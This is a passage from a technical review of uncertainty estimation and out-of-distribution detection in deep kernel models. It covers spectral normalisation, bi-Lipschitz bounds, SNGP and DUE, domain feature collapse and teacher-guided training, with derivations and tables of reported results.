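They add that the original argument would apply to any kernel. An ordinary squared exponential kernel can shrink its determinant by making the length-scale very large. If training did that, standard Gaussian process fits would be almost straight lines, which they are not.

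An example with two inputs is enough to show which claims are correct. The inputs have similarity k, ŝ² is 0.01, and the targets are either equal (1 and 1) or opposite (1 and −1). Lower values in the table mean a higher marginal likelihood.

| Similarity k | Log-determinant part alone | Whole penalty, equal targets | Whole penalty, opposite targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
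| 0.61 | −0.21 | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | −1.95 | −2.65 | 2.65 |

The log-determinant alone favours merging the inputs in both cases. Once σ² adjusts to the data, merging inputs with opposite targets makes the objective worse, as Wilson and colleagues say. This refutes the claim that the log-determinant dominates training regardless of the targets, but their reply has no new experiments and does not explain the near-perfect correlations that Ober and colleagues measured. Wilson and colleagues agree that the marginal likelihood can be a poor guide to performance on new data.

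The column for equal targets matters more for unseen classes. Both parts of the penalty favour merging inputs that share a target, and when ŝ² is close to zero, the reward for merging them has no limit. Much of the result of van Amersfoort and colleagues therefore still holds for training inputs of the same class. But the marginal likelihood contains only training inputs, so no term in it pushes a dog towards the cats. A dog can still land among the cats if it differs from them mainly in the ways that cats differ from one another.

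An ordinary classifier can also merge dogs with cats, even though its loss contains no determinant. The dispute matters for choosing a training objective, but a builder has to deal with feature collapse whichever side is right. Wilson and colleagues do not discuss unseen classes.

Ober and colleagues found one remedy that leaves f unconstrained. They sampled many sets of weights in proportion to their probability and averaged the predictions, instead of keeping only the best set. On the one-dimensional problem, this removed the overfitting and made the uncertainty outside the data even larger than that of a standard Gaussian process. Averaging might also help with unseen classes, since a class that one feature map merges with the cats may stay separate under another, but they did not test this. The exact sampling method also takes too much computation for large image datasets, so they used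 a rougher one there.

### The bi-Lipschitz condition

A map f is bi-Lipschitz if there are two constants, 0 < L₁ ≤ L₂, such that for every pair of inputs

L₁‖x − x'‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x')‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x'‖.

The upper bound keeps f smooth, so a tiny change to an image cannot move its features far. The lower bound rules out exact collapse. If an unseen input lies at least D from every training input, its features lie at least L₁D from those of every training input, and its similarity to any of them under a squared exponential kernel is at most exp(−L₁²D²/2ℓ²).

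How much this helps depends on L₁. In the two-dimensional example of the previous section, f divided the second coordinate by its length-scale ℓ₂. With ℓ₂ = 30, f is bi-Lipschitz with L₁ = 1/30 and L₂ = 1, but the unseen class still had a similarity of 0.995 to a known one. Knowing that a feature map is bi-Lipschitz is therefore of little use without knowing the constants.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe three ways to encourage a deep kernel to preserve distances. One is a two-sided gradient penalty, used in DUQ (Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification, 2020), the oldest of these deep kernel methods. DUQ gives each known class a central point in feature space and measures uncertainty by the kernel distance to the closest one. During training, it also computes how steeply the output changes at each input and penalises slopes above or below a fixed value. The penalty is a soft constraint,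 so violations increase the loss but are still possible, and it applies only at the inputs used in training. It also slows training, because each step has to differentiate a gradient. In van Amersfoort and colleagues' timings, DUQ took 3.5 times as long as a standard network.

Another option is a reversible network, in which each layer's input can be recovered from its output. If the network also avoids reducing the size of its representation, this approach can guarantee the bi-Lipschitz condition, but it needs much more memory and can be hard to train. Reversibility alone is not enough for a detector, because a reversible layer can still shrink distances, for example by dividing a coordinate by 30.

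The most widely used approach combines spectral normalisation with residual connections. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to this field with SNGP (Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process). Van Amersfoort and colleagues also use it in DUE (Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation), and found it more stable than the gradient penalty and much less computationally demanding than a reversible network. Liu and colleagues also object that, on a residual network, the gradient penalty can force the trained part of each block towards zero, so that the block just copies its input.

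### Deriving the bounds for a residual network

A residual block adds its input to the output of a few trained layers g:

h(x) = x + g(x).

Suppose g can stretch distances by at most a factor c, so that ‖g(x) − g(x')‖ ≤ c‖x − x'‖. The difference between two outputs of the block is (x − x') + (g(x) − g(x')). The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths and at least their difference, so

(1 − c)‖x − x'‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x')‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x'‖.

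The copy of x that bypasses g keeps the two inputs apart, and g cannot cancel this separation if c is below 1. For n blocks in a row the factors multiply, so L₁ = (1 − c)ⁿ and L₂ = (1 + c)ⁿ. The table shows both constants for ten blocks. Its last column lists the smallest distance after f that the bound allows for two inputs three units apart.

| c | L₁ | L₂ | Three units become at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
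| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.00098 | 58 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 613 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 | 0 | 1,024 | 0 |

At c = 1 the lower bound disappears, because g(x) = −x satisfies the constraint and makes the block map every input to zero. Above 1, the formula gives a negative number, or a meaningless power of a negative number, and does not limit collapse.

These are worst-case bounds. Distances reach the lower bound only if every block shrinks the same pair of inputs as much as it can, and a trained network may shrink them far less. How much less has to be measured, because the guarantee for ten blocks with c = 0.9 is too weak for a detector to use.

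Spectral normalisation limits c. The spectral norm of a weight matrix W is its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which W can stretch a vector. After each training step, the method estimates this norm by power iteration, which repeatedly applies W and its transpose to a vector so that the vector turns towards the direction of greatest stretch. One iteration per step is usually enough because the weights change little between steps. The method rescales W only if the estimate exceeds a chosen limit, multiplying W by the limit divided by the estimate.

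Without the residual connection, spectral normalisation would not prevent collapse, because it only limits how much a matrix can stretch its inputs, and a matrix of zeros satisfies that limit.

### The limits used in practice

The lower bound holds only if c is below 1, so the first thing to check in any paper or codebase is the limit its experiments used.

| Experiment | Limit on the spectral norm | Lower factor guaranteed by the residual blocks |
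| --- | --- | --- |
| DUE, two-dimensional toy data, 4 layers | 0.95 | 0.000006 |
| DUE, medical regression, 3 layers | 0.95 | 0.0001 |
| DUE, CIFAR-10 | 3 | None |
| SNGP, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 6 | None |
| SNGP, language model BERT | 0.95, on one layer only | None for the network as a whole |

Both groups set the limit to the smallest value that did not noticeably hurt classification accuracy. On images that value was well above 1, so the experiments that made the methods known as detectors ran without any guaranteed lower bound. For BERT, Liu and colleagues normalised only a layer near the output, because they judged that pretraining had already made the rest of the network preserve distances.

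They acknowledge the gap. A limit below 1 is sufficient for the bi-Lipschitz condition but not necessary, so a network with a looser limit may still preserve distances reasonably well. They suggest that the normalisation may not control the true norm of a convolution precisely, or that something else may be keeping the inputs apart.

The control is imprecise. For convolutions larger than one pixel, van Amersfoort and colleagues use an approximation that underestimates the norm, so the true norm can exceed the limit. A residual block in their network, a Wide ResNet, also contains two convolutions, so even if each were held exactly to the limit of 3, the two together could stretch distances ninefold.

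Batch normalisation loosens the constraint further. It divides each channel of the features by its standard deviation and multiplies it by a learned scale γ, so it can stretch distances by up to the largest value of |γ|/√variance across the channels. In ordinary trained networks, van Amersfoort and colleagues found values of up to about 12, with 95% of channels above 1. SNGP constrains only the convolutions and leaves these factors unconstrained. DUE also constrains the batch normalisation layers, which gives the network a finite upper bound but no lower bound when the limit is 3.

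Downsampling is a more basic obstacle. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and the Wide ResNet reduces it to 640 features. Any continuous map from 3,072 dimensions to 640 gives some different inputs the same features, so L₁ must be zero for the condition to cover every possible image. L₁ can be positive only on a smaller set, such as the images that cameras actually produce. Liu and colleagues note that networks can approximately preserve distances despite a large reduction in dimension, but for detecting unseen classes, the smaller set would have to include those classes. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give the downsampling layers as a reason why DUE's uncertainty has no guarantee.

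### Did the constraint improve detection?

The previous section compared two unconstrained deep kernels on house numbers, SV-DKL and GPDNN, which differ mainly in how they approximate the Gaussian process. In 2021, van Amersfoort and colleagues also trained both with the constraint and repeated the test. GPDNN with the constraint is called DUE, and these results popularised it. The last row, from the same paper, is an ordinary classifier that uses the spread of its predicted probabilities as the detection score.

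| Method | Feature map | AUROC | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SV-DKL | VGG-19, unconstrained | 0.498 | 93.6% |
| SV-DKL | Wide ResNet, constrained | 0.959 | 95.7% |
| GPDNN | VGG-19, unconstrained | 0.876 | 93.7% |
| GPDNN (DUE) | Wide ResNet, constrained | 0.958 | 95.6% |
| Ordinary classifier | Wide ResNet, unconstrained | 0.932 | 96.2% |

The two SV-DKL rows differ in architecture as well as in the constraint, so the jump from 0.498 to 0.959 cannot be attributed to spectral normalisation alone. VGG-19 is an older design without residual connections, and its accuracy is lower. The last row suggests that the architecture matters a good deal, since a Wide ResNet with neither a constraint nor a Gaussian process reached 0.932. The table lacks a deep kernel on an unconstrained Wide ResNet.

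Liu and colleagues did run that comparison for SNGP, training the same Wide ResNet and Gaussian process layer with and without spectral normalisation. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is again better.

| Trained on | Unseen images | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.976 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.887 | 0.905 |
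| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.876 | 0.923 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.746 | 0.801 |

Normalisation helped in all four tests, by between 0.014 and 0.055. This is better evidence than the DUE table, and it suggests a modest benefit rather than a large improvement from chance-level performance. The gain can't come from a guaranteed lower bound, because the limit was 6. The network may have preserved distances better than its limit required, or normalisation may have helped just by making f smoother. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

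### How random features lose their uncertainty

SNGP and DUE also differ in the output layer, which matters when the training set is large. Exact Gaussian process inference on N training examples requires inverting an N × N matrix, and the computation grows with the cube of N, so both methods approximate the Gaussian process.

SNGP replaces the kernel by an inner product of D random features,

φ(x) = √(2/D) · cos(Wf(x) + b),

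where W and b are random and stay fixed. For large D, φ(x)ᵀφ(x') is close to the squared exponential kernel. The Gaussian process then becomes a linear model with D weights for each class, and D was 1,024 in the image experiments. The variance at a new input x* is φ*ᵀΣφ*, with

Σ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ wᵢφᵢφᵢᵀ.

The sum runs over the training examples, and wᵢ is p(1 − p) for a predicted class probability p. Each example adds certainty in the direction of its own feature vector. But there are only D directions, and φ* is a combination of them even if x* resembles nothing in the training data. Once the training examples cover all of them, every further example makes the model more certain everywhere.

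If the training features spread evenly over the D directions and every wᵢ is 1, the variance at any input is about 1/(1 + N/D), however far the input lies from the training data. With D = 1,024, this is 0.51 for a thousand training examples and 0.001 for a million. In practice, more data lowers the variance more slowly, because real training features cover the directions unevenly and wᵢ is small wherever the classifier is confident.

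An exact Gaussian process with the squared exponential kernel does not have this problem, because its Φ has infinitely many dimensions. The Φ of a distant input is almost orthogonal to those of the training inputs, so data elsewhere barely reduces the variance at that input.

DUE keeps the original kernel and summarises the training set with a small number of inducing points, which are artificial examples whose positions in feature space are adjusted during training. An input far from all of them has the full prior variance. Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared the two approximations on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the data. SNGP was very uncertain in the gap when trained on a thousand points, but with a million its uncertainty there was indistinguishable from its uncertainty where it had data. DUE's uncertainty in the gap hardly changed. Inducing points also add little computation.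 Ten were enough for CIFAR-10, and training took about 3% longer than for a standard network. Using a thousand did not improve accuracy.

Like any other output layer, inducing points cannot help with an unseen class that f has already placed among the known ones.

### Distance between pixels and distance between classes

Even a perfect bi-Lipschitz map preserves only the distance used to compare its inputs. For images, spectral normalisation controls the Euclidean distance between pixel values, which can be large between a picture and a slightly shifted copy but small between photos of a dog and a cat on the same sofa in the same light.

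The bounds themselves show how restrictive this is. Suppose a detector flags an input when the distance from its features to the closest training features exceeds a threshold. Let every fresh image of a known class lie within pixel distance d of some training image, and every image of the unseen class lie at least D from all of them. After f, the known images are at most L₂d from the training features and the unseen ones at least L₁D. The bounds guarantee a threshold that separates the two only if

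D/d > L₂/L₁.

For ten blocks with c = 0.1, the ratio on the right is about 7.4, so the bounds alone guarantee detection only if the unseen images are more than seven times as far away in pixels as new images from known classes. For c = 0.9, the ratio is about 6 × 10¹². Because the ratio is never less than 1, D is larger than d whenever the bounds alone guarantee detection, and a detector that compared raw pixels would also detect the unseen class without any network.

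A trained network can preserve distances better than its bounds guarantee. Training stretches the differences that separate the labels, and the constraint is meant to keep the others from vanishing. Liu and colleagues argue that the two bounds together favour a meaningful distance, because the upper bound makes f less sensitive to meaningless changes in pixels and the lower bound keeps f sensitive to meaningful ones. Their formal definition assumes a suitable distance on the inputs, such as similarity of meaning for sentences. Spectral normalisation does not supply that distance, and the lower bound protects a shift of three pixels just as much as a change in the shape of a muzzle.

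This also explains why the methods look so convincing on two-dimensional test problems, where novelty means Euclidean distance from the data. Liu and colleagues show that SNGP with a 12-layer network produces almost the same map of uncertainty as a Gaussian process applied directly to the plane.

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, raised the same objection about pixel distance. They also tested whether a stronger constraint gives better uncertainty estimates, as it should if these methods work because they preserve distance. They trained several methods on handwritten digits, varying the strength of the constraint, and tested them on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees. For each method, they correlated the strength of the constraint with how well the method's uncertainty ranked correct predictions ahead of wrong ones.

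| Method | Constraint on f | Correlation between strength and quality of the ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DUQ | Gradient penalty | −0.83 |
| DDU | Spectral normalisation | −0.30 |
| SNGP | Spectral normalisation | 0.58 |
| MIR | Reconstruction of the input | 0.76 |

DDU (Deep Deterministic Uncertainty) fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each known class and treats inputs in low-density regions as uncertain. MIR trains f to retain enough information to rebuild the input and does not constrain distances. For DUQ, stronger regularization went with clearly worse uncertainty estimates. Postels and colleagues found a clear positive relationship between regularization strength and the quality of these estimates only for MIR. They also report that, for the distance-based methods, regularization strength did not correlate strongly with the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

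The test used only a small perceptron with three hidden layers. If that network had no residual connections, spectral normalisation gave it no lower bound on distances to strengthen. The test also did not measure detection of new classes, because it used rotated digits, which are known classes with a changed appearance, and assessed the ranking of right and wrong predictions.

Postels and colleagues describe these methods as competitive at detecting out-of-distribution data, but the methods' results are mixed at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions was 0.782 for an ordinary classifier, 0.833 for SNGP, 0.773 for DUQ and 0.673 for DDU. On images from a driving simulator with changing light and rain, SNGP scored 0.853, about the same as the ordinary classifier's 0.854, while DDU fell to 0.467, slightly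 worse than chance. A method can be good at detecting unusual road scenes but bad at telling whether it has labelled them correctly, so a builder who needs both should not expect one score to do both.

They also found that DUQ did not converge on CIFAR-100. They attribute this to its class centres, which become noisy with 100 classes and few images of each. Liu and colleagues report 78.5% accuracy for DUQ on the same dataset, so training it is possible but evidently difficult.

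### Use and assessment in 2025 and 2026

Spectral normalisation with residual connections is still used, sometimes for purposes other than detection. In *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) build a deep kernel for problems with very many outputs, including a climate model with over 10,000. They cite the overfitting that Ober and colleagues described and use the constraint to prevent it. Their networks are small, about five layers deep and ten units wide, and they tune the limit on the spectral norm. They give only the upper bound for their network, (1 + limit)ᴸ for L layers, which concerns smoothness. This use is sensible, but good predictions from such a model are not evidence that it would detect an unseen class.

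In their 2025 reply, Wilson and colleagues say that the best way to train a deep kernel depends on the architecture and the application. The options they list are training the network and kernel together, fine-tuning a pretrained network, and freezing a pretrained network and fitting only the kernel. They mention weight decay as a possible regulariser but don't mention constraining distances. The argument about the determinant doesn't apply when the network is frozen, because the marginal likelihood no longer shapes f. Where the unseen classes land then depends entirely on the pretraining.

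*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), still places the constrained methods DDU, DUQ and DUE in the top tier for out-of-distribution detection with little computation, although it ranks ensembles of separately trained networks as the gold standard for uncertainty overall. The DUE experiments fit that ranking. An ensemble of five networks reached an AUROC of 0.967 on house numbers, against 0.958 for DUE, but needed five times the computation. However, house numbers look very different from CIFAR-10 images, so a high score on them does not show how the same network would handle a new animal.

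## Keeping information that the known labels do not need

A network whose known classes are all of one kind can fail to detect even an input very unlike them. For example, a tissue classifier trains only on microscope slides, so predicting its labels never requires it to encode whether an input is a slide. Spectral normalisation aims to preserve all pixel differences equally. Another approach is to make the network retain more information about its inputs than the labels require, or to take that information from a second network trained on more varied images.

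### What full compression would discard

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) call this kind of image a domain and set out to prove that training on a single domain removes information specific to that domain from the features.

Their theorem splits an input x into two independent parts: the domain features x_d, which mark it as a microscope slide, and the class features x_y, which determine its label y. The feature vector z = f(x) must keep everything that x reveals about the label. Among all such vectors, it must minimise

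L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y).

I is mutual information, the number of bits one variable gives about another, and β is a constant that sets the trade-off. This objective is called the information bottleneck. The theorem's conclusion is that I(x_d; z) = 0.

In outline, the proof starts from the fact that f adds no randomness, so I(x; z) equals the entropy H(z), roughly the number of bits needed to record z. I(z; y) is the same for every z that keeps all the label information, so only H(z) is left to minimise. Bits about x_d are independent of the label and would only increase H(z), so the best z contains none.

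By the same reasoning, z loses much more than the domain. At the minimum, H(z) equals the entropy of the label, so z is just the label in another form. A classifier of six tissue types would then give its training slides only six feature vectors, and z would keep nothing that distinguishes two slides of the same type.

This loss of domain information, which Yang and colleagues call "inevitable", depends on the assumptions. Independence fails when the surroundings help to predict the label. For example, sky helps to tell aeroplanes from trucks, so keeping information about it can help a network trained on both. Yang and colleagues accept this, and say that collections as varied as ImageNet have almost no domain features. Independence can also fail within one domain, for example if most of the tumour slides come from one hospital with its own staining.

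Minimality is a stronger assumption. Ordinary training minimises a classification loss that has no term for H(z), and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not occur in practice. For example, the network that Yang, Steinhardt and Hu trained on merged CIFAR-10 classes still retained some information about the original ten.

The theorem also doesn't determine where f sends images from another domain, because mutual information is an average over a distribution of inputs and the training loss depends only on the training images. One map could send every slide to one of six points according to its tissue type, and every picture of a digit to a seventh point. Another could treat the slides the same way but send the digits to the first six points. The two maps have the same loss, because training contains no digits, and both satisfy I(x_d; z) = 0 over the slides, but the first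 makes every digit easy to detect.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, partly closes this gap. It considers a linear feature map z = Ax and inputs x = ya + s, where the label y is 1 or −1, a is the direction that separates the classes, and s is variation unrelated to the label. Training includes weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Any part of A that responds to directions orthogonal to a increases the penalty without helping to predict y, so the best A has no such part. A change of domain in those directions then leaves z unchanged.

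Deep networks seem to go a long way towards this without reaching it. The 2026 paper measures the effective rank of the features, which is roughly the number of directions that carry their variation. For a ResNet-50 trained on six types of colon tissue, it was 5.2 out of a possible 2,048. On six of eight single-domain collections, it was within about 15% of the number of known classes. But in 38 of 40 training splits, unfamiliar images extended further outside the main known-class directions than known images did. So training on one domain greatly shrinks the signal but usually doesn't erase it, and its loss is "inevitable" only for the idealised objective.

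### Fine-tuned and frozen features compared

Yang and colleagues ran their experiments on eleven single-domain collections, including colon tissue, satellite images, food, butterflies and yoga poses. They withheld a random third of the classes in each collection as near unseen classes, and repeated this with five random choices. For far unseen classes, they used digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, everyday objects and chest X-rays.

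They fine-tuned two networks on the remaining classes. One was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and the other was DINOv2, pretrained without labels on a very wide range of images. They also tested DINOv2 frozen, with no training on the known classes.

The figures below average FPR@95 over ten of the collections. The tests used the OpenOOD software, so FPR@95 here is the share of known-class images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of images from unseen classes. Random guessing would give 95%. The softmax score is one minus the largest predicted probability, and the Mahalanobis score is a distance that gives more weight to directions in which the known classes vary little.

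| Feature map | Score | Near unseen classes | Far unseen classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Softmax | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbours | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| DINOv2, frozen | Nearest neighbours | 79.7% | 0.9% |

The two DINOv2 rows are the cleanest comparison because they share the original network and the score. Fine-tuning made near classes easier to detect and far ones much harder.

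The first three rows show that the score is responsible for part of the failure. The ResNet-50 is the same in all three, yet the figure for far classes drops from 38.9% to 16.2% with a change of score. With colon tissue as the known domain and textures as the unseen images, it drops from 96.1% to 13.2%. Much of the domain information must therefore have survived fine-tuning. (The abstract's striking figure of 53% for handwritten digits is really the average over all eight outside collections. For digits alone it was 38.2%.)

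Yang and colleagues link detection to information through Fano's inequality. If z carries I bits about which of two equally common domains an input comes from, any detector's error rate e must satisfy

−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) ≥ 1 − I.

With half a bit of information, the detector is wrong at least 11% of the time, and with a tenth of a bit, at least 32%. Good detection therefore proves that the information is there, but as they acknowledge, it could also be there when detection is poor. Their experiments do not show that I(x_d; z) is zero.

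Domain information does little to help detect near unseen classes. Images of a withheld tissue type are also microscope slides, so a detector can reject them only by what distinguishes that tissue from the known types. Frozen DINOv2 features often represent such differences weakly. For butterfly species, the frozen features gave 93.0%, barely better than guessing, while the fine-tuned ResNet-50 with the softmax score did better, at 50.7%. Clothing was an exception, where the frozen features did better, at 65.6% compared with 75.6% for the fine-tuned network.

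Fine-tuning on some butterflies probably produces features that also help with other butterflies, which would agree with the results of Yoo and colleagues. But the benefit is too small, because even in the best row of the table, catching 95% of images from near unseen classes means flagging about 60% of known-class images.

### Filtering in two stages

Since each feature map is good at what the other is bad at, Yang and colleagues use both:

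1. Pass the image through the frozen DINOv2 and measure the distance to its 50th-nearest training image. If this exceeds the 99th percentile of the same distance among the training images, flag the image as coming from another domain.
2. Otherwise, pass the image through the fine-tuned network and apply an ordinary detection score there.

Averaging the two scores would be simpler, but where one network is strong, the other would weaken the result. The results for the fine-tuned ResNet-50 are below. ReAct is a logit-based score computed after capping unusually large activations.

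| Second-stage score | Near, without filter | Near, with filter | Far, without filter | Far, with filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 64.3% | 25.8% | 2.5% |
| ReAct | 71.9% | 72.3% | 47.7% | 4.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 60.0% | 16.2% | 11.8% |

The filter nearly solved the far problem for two of the three scores. It is unclear why it helped the third, the Mahalanobis score, so much less. The near problem did not improve, and with the fine-tuned DINOv2 and nearest neighbours the near figure got slightly worse, rising from 61.9% to 65.2%.

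The filter requires a second network at run time, and its threshold gives it a false-alarm rate of about 1% before the second stage adds any. It also depends on the known domain being compact. The collection of rock photographs, which the averages leave out, contains close-ups, landscapes and a marble countertop. These outliers raised the distance threshold to 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue, and FPR@95 on far classes was still 52.5% with the filter and nearest neighbours. Lowering the threshold percentile from 99 to 98 reduced FPR@95 to 27.9% but caused more false alarms. Yang and colleagues tuned their settings on images from Tiny ImageNet, one of the far test collections, so the far results may be slightly optimistic.

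A deep kernel can combine the two spaces directly. The product of two kernels is again a kernel, so one can use

k(x, x') = k₁(f₁(x), f₁(x')) · k₂(f₂(x), f₂(x')),

with f₁ fine-tuned and f₂ frozen. Its value is close to 1 only if both maps place the inputs close together. A Gaussian process with this kernel returns to its prior variance for any input that lies far from the training data in either space. The length-scale of k₂ should not be trained on the labels, however. If the frozen features add nothing to the prediction, training may lengthen it until k₂ is close to 1 everywhere, just as ℓ₂ grew in the two-dimensional example. This is a design that follows from the mathematics, and none of the experiments here tested it.

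### Reconstruction and contrastive losses

When a second network takes too much compute to run, a single network can be trained to keep both kinds of information. MIR, one of the methods that Postels and colleagues tested, does this with a decoder that reconstructs the input from the features of one layer. Those features must therefore keep details of the input whether or not a label depends on them, and the method does not require choosing a distance between images.

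But a decoder can recover differences that f has made too small to detect with an ordinary distance. This is a reason to pair reconstruction with a score that rescales the features, as MIR does by fitting a Gaussian to each class. The decoder must also reproduce backgrounds and lighting, which may leave less capacity for the differences between similar classes. The rotated-digit test in the previous section gives no detection rates for unseen classes, near or far.

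Postels and colleagues list one version of contrastive training as a way to keep information. It trains the network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to different images, even those of the same class. The network must therefore keep the information that distinguishes individual images, except for whatever the alterations change. If the alterations include random changes of colour, the network learns to ignore colour, which might be what distinguishes a new class.

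Supervised contrastive training pulls together images with the same label, so its loss again doesn't reward preserving differences that the labels don't need. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 this way and obtained 61.5% on near classes and 32.9% on far ones with nearest neighbours. Their ordinary ResNet-50 had 64.4% and 25.8%, but it started from ImageNet weights while the contrastive one started from scratch, so the far result may be due more to the missing pretraining than to the loss. Neither this experiment nor the later one tests the unsupervised version as a remedy.

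### Learning from a frozen teacher

Teacher-Guided Training, the method proposed in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, uses the frozen DINOv2 during training and discards it afterwards. Let u(x) be DINOv2's feature vector for an image, μ the average of these vectors over the training set, and P the projection onto the directions in which the known-class means differ. The training target is

u_dom(x) = (I − P)(u(x) − μ),

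where I is the identity matrix. This is what remains of DINOv2's features once the average differences between known classes are gone. A small extra network h then tries to predict the target from the student's features z, and the total loss is

classification loss + λ · average of [1 − cos(h(z), u_dom(x))].

The student can reduce the second term only if z contains information about differences within the known classes. After training, only the student remains, so detection needs no extra computation.

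Yang and colleagues tested this on eight single-domain collections, again with about a third of the classes withheld. The table gives FPR@95, as defined above, for a ResNet-50.

| Training | Near, Mahalanobis | Near, nearest neighbours | Far, Mahalanobis | Far, nearest neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 70.3% | 25.6% | 35.0% |
| Supervised contrastive | 80.8% | 64.7% | 32.0% | 44.4% |
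| Teacher-guided | 59.1% | 68.4% | 13.9% | 22.7% |
| Frozen DINOv2 alone | 81.2% | not reported | 1.1% | not reported |

(For nearest neighbours on far classes, the paper's text gives 20.1% instead of the 22.7% in its results table.)

Guidance from the teacher improved detection of both near and far classes for each score. The near result is more surprising, because DINOv2 on its own is so poor at near classes. It suggests that DINOv2's features contain relevant detail that an ordinary distance on them does not capture. Still, a near-class figure of 59.1% is not good enough for a dependable alarm, and Yang and colleagues regard detection within a single domain as largely unsolved.

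Accuracy rose on five of the eight collections, by as much as 7.7 percentage points for rocks, hardly changed on two, and fell by 4.1 points for yoga poses. When the student was itself a DINOv2, the far figure for the Mahalanobis score improved only from 22.3% to 21.5%, probably because the student started from the same weights as the teacher and so gained little from it.

The right λ depends on the score, so a builder has to tune the two together. On satellite images, increasing λ from 0.5 to 1.5 reduced the near figure for ReAct from 68.7% to 36.6%, but raised it for the Mahalanobis score from 37.5% to 42.8%.

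### Tightening or loosening the known classes

Teacher-Guided Training works against neural collapse, whereas Harun and colleagues found that more collapse went with better detection. To discourage collapse in the main part of their network, they add the penalty

−(1/N) Σₙ log(minᵢ ‖zₙ − zᵢ‖),

where the minimum is the distance from each of the N feature vectors in a batch to its nearest neighbour, after scaling all vectors to length 1. If a class shrinks towards a single point, these distances approach zero and the penalty grows without limit. Detection uses the output of the two extra layers, which encourage collapse.

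The next table compares this design with ordinary networks without the penalty or the fixed layers. The eight unseen collections include birds, flowers, aircraft and pets. The averages do not separate near from far classes. FPR@95 here is the share of unseen images accepted as known.

| Network | FPR@95, ordinary | FPR@95, controlled | Classification error, ordinary | Classification error, controlled |
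| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG17 | 94.9% | 65.1% | 12.2% | 12.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 97.4% | 69.7% | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| ViT-Tiny | 90.2% | 83.2% | 31.8% | 32.0% |

The method lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. Its detection gains start from a very low base, because the ordinary networks were close to guessing. Collapse cannot fully explain these gains. A version with one extra layer instead of two had slightly tighter classes, yet it accepted 87.4% of the unseen images. ViT-Tiny, a small transformer, had looser classes under the new method than under ordinary training but still detected more unseen images.

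*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) tested the effect of tighter classes more directly and got the opposite result. Centre loss is a penalty that pulls the features of each known class together. Adding it when training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4% but lowered the average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. The AUROC fell on house numbers (0.937 to 0.916), on 50 CIFAR-100 classes chosen for having no counterpart in CIFAR-10 (0.908 to 0.896), and very slightly on random noise.

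This is weak evidence. The comparison used one random seed, and over five seeds the average AUROC with centre loss had a standard deviation of 0.0085, not much smaller than the difference of 0.012. The final score came from a small network that had trained on 5,000 house-number images, so house numbers were not entirely new to it. Ray also avoided CIFAR-100 classes close to the known ones, so we can conclude little about near classes from the experiment.

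The results may conflict because the studies used different known classes. The directions that separate 100 varied ImageNet classes cover many differences between images, so a network may be able to compress each class without losing much of the information needed to distinguish an unseen class. The directions that separate six types of colon tissue cover very few differences. But the studies also used different scores, and none of them varied the diversity of the known classes alone. Without such an experiment, a builder can't assume that tighter clusters help or that they hurt.

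### When pretraining has already covered the class

In all the results with DINOv2, a class missing from the builder's labelled data may still appear in the images used to pretrain the network. A test with such a class shows how well the system detects something its labels omit, but not how well it would detect something entirely new to the network, such as a manufacturing defect that nobody has photographed.

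Yang and colleagues added chest X-rays to their tests to address this, because they believed DINOv2 had trained on neither X-rays nor colon slides. The frozen features separated the two almost perfectly, with an FPR@95 of 0.1%. But the fine-tuned ResNet-50 with the plain softmax score also reached 3.3%, its best result on any of the eight outside collections, so chest X-rays were an easy case, and they are also a far class. The test supports using frozen features to filter out other domains, including ones that are rare in pretraining, but it didn't cover near classes that pretraining lacked.

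Pretraining on similar images doesn't guarantee that a model's features will detect unseen classes either. DINOv2 was very probably trained on many pictures of butterflies and cooked dishes, yet its frozen features scored 93.0% on withheld butterfly classes and 80.0% on withheld dish classes.

If the classes likely to appear in use are ordinary objects that pretraining also covered, that exposure is a real advantage, and a test that includes it is fair. If they are likely to be new to the pretrained network as well, the test should use images that pretraining cannot have contained, such as private images or images from an instrument built after pretraining. If the network was pretrained on labelled classes, the builder should also check the list of labels, because the network was trained directly to separate those classes.

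### When to freeze, fine-tune or keep two spaces

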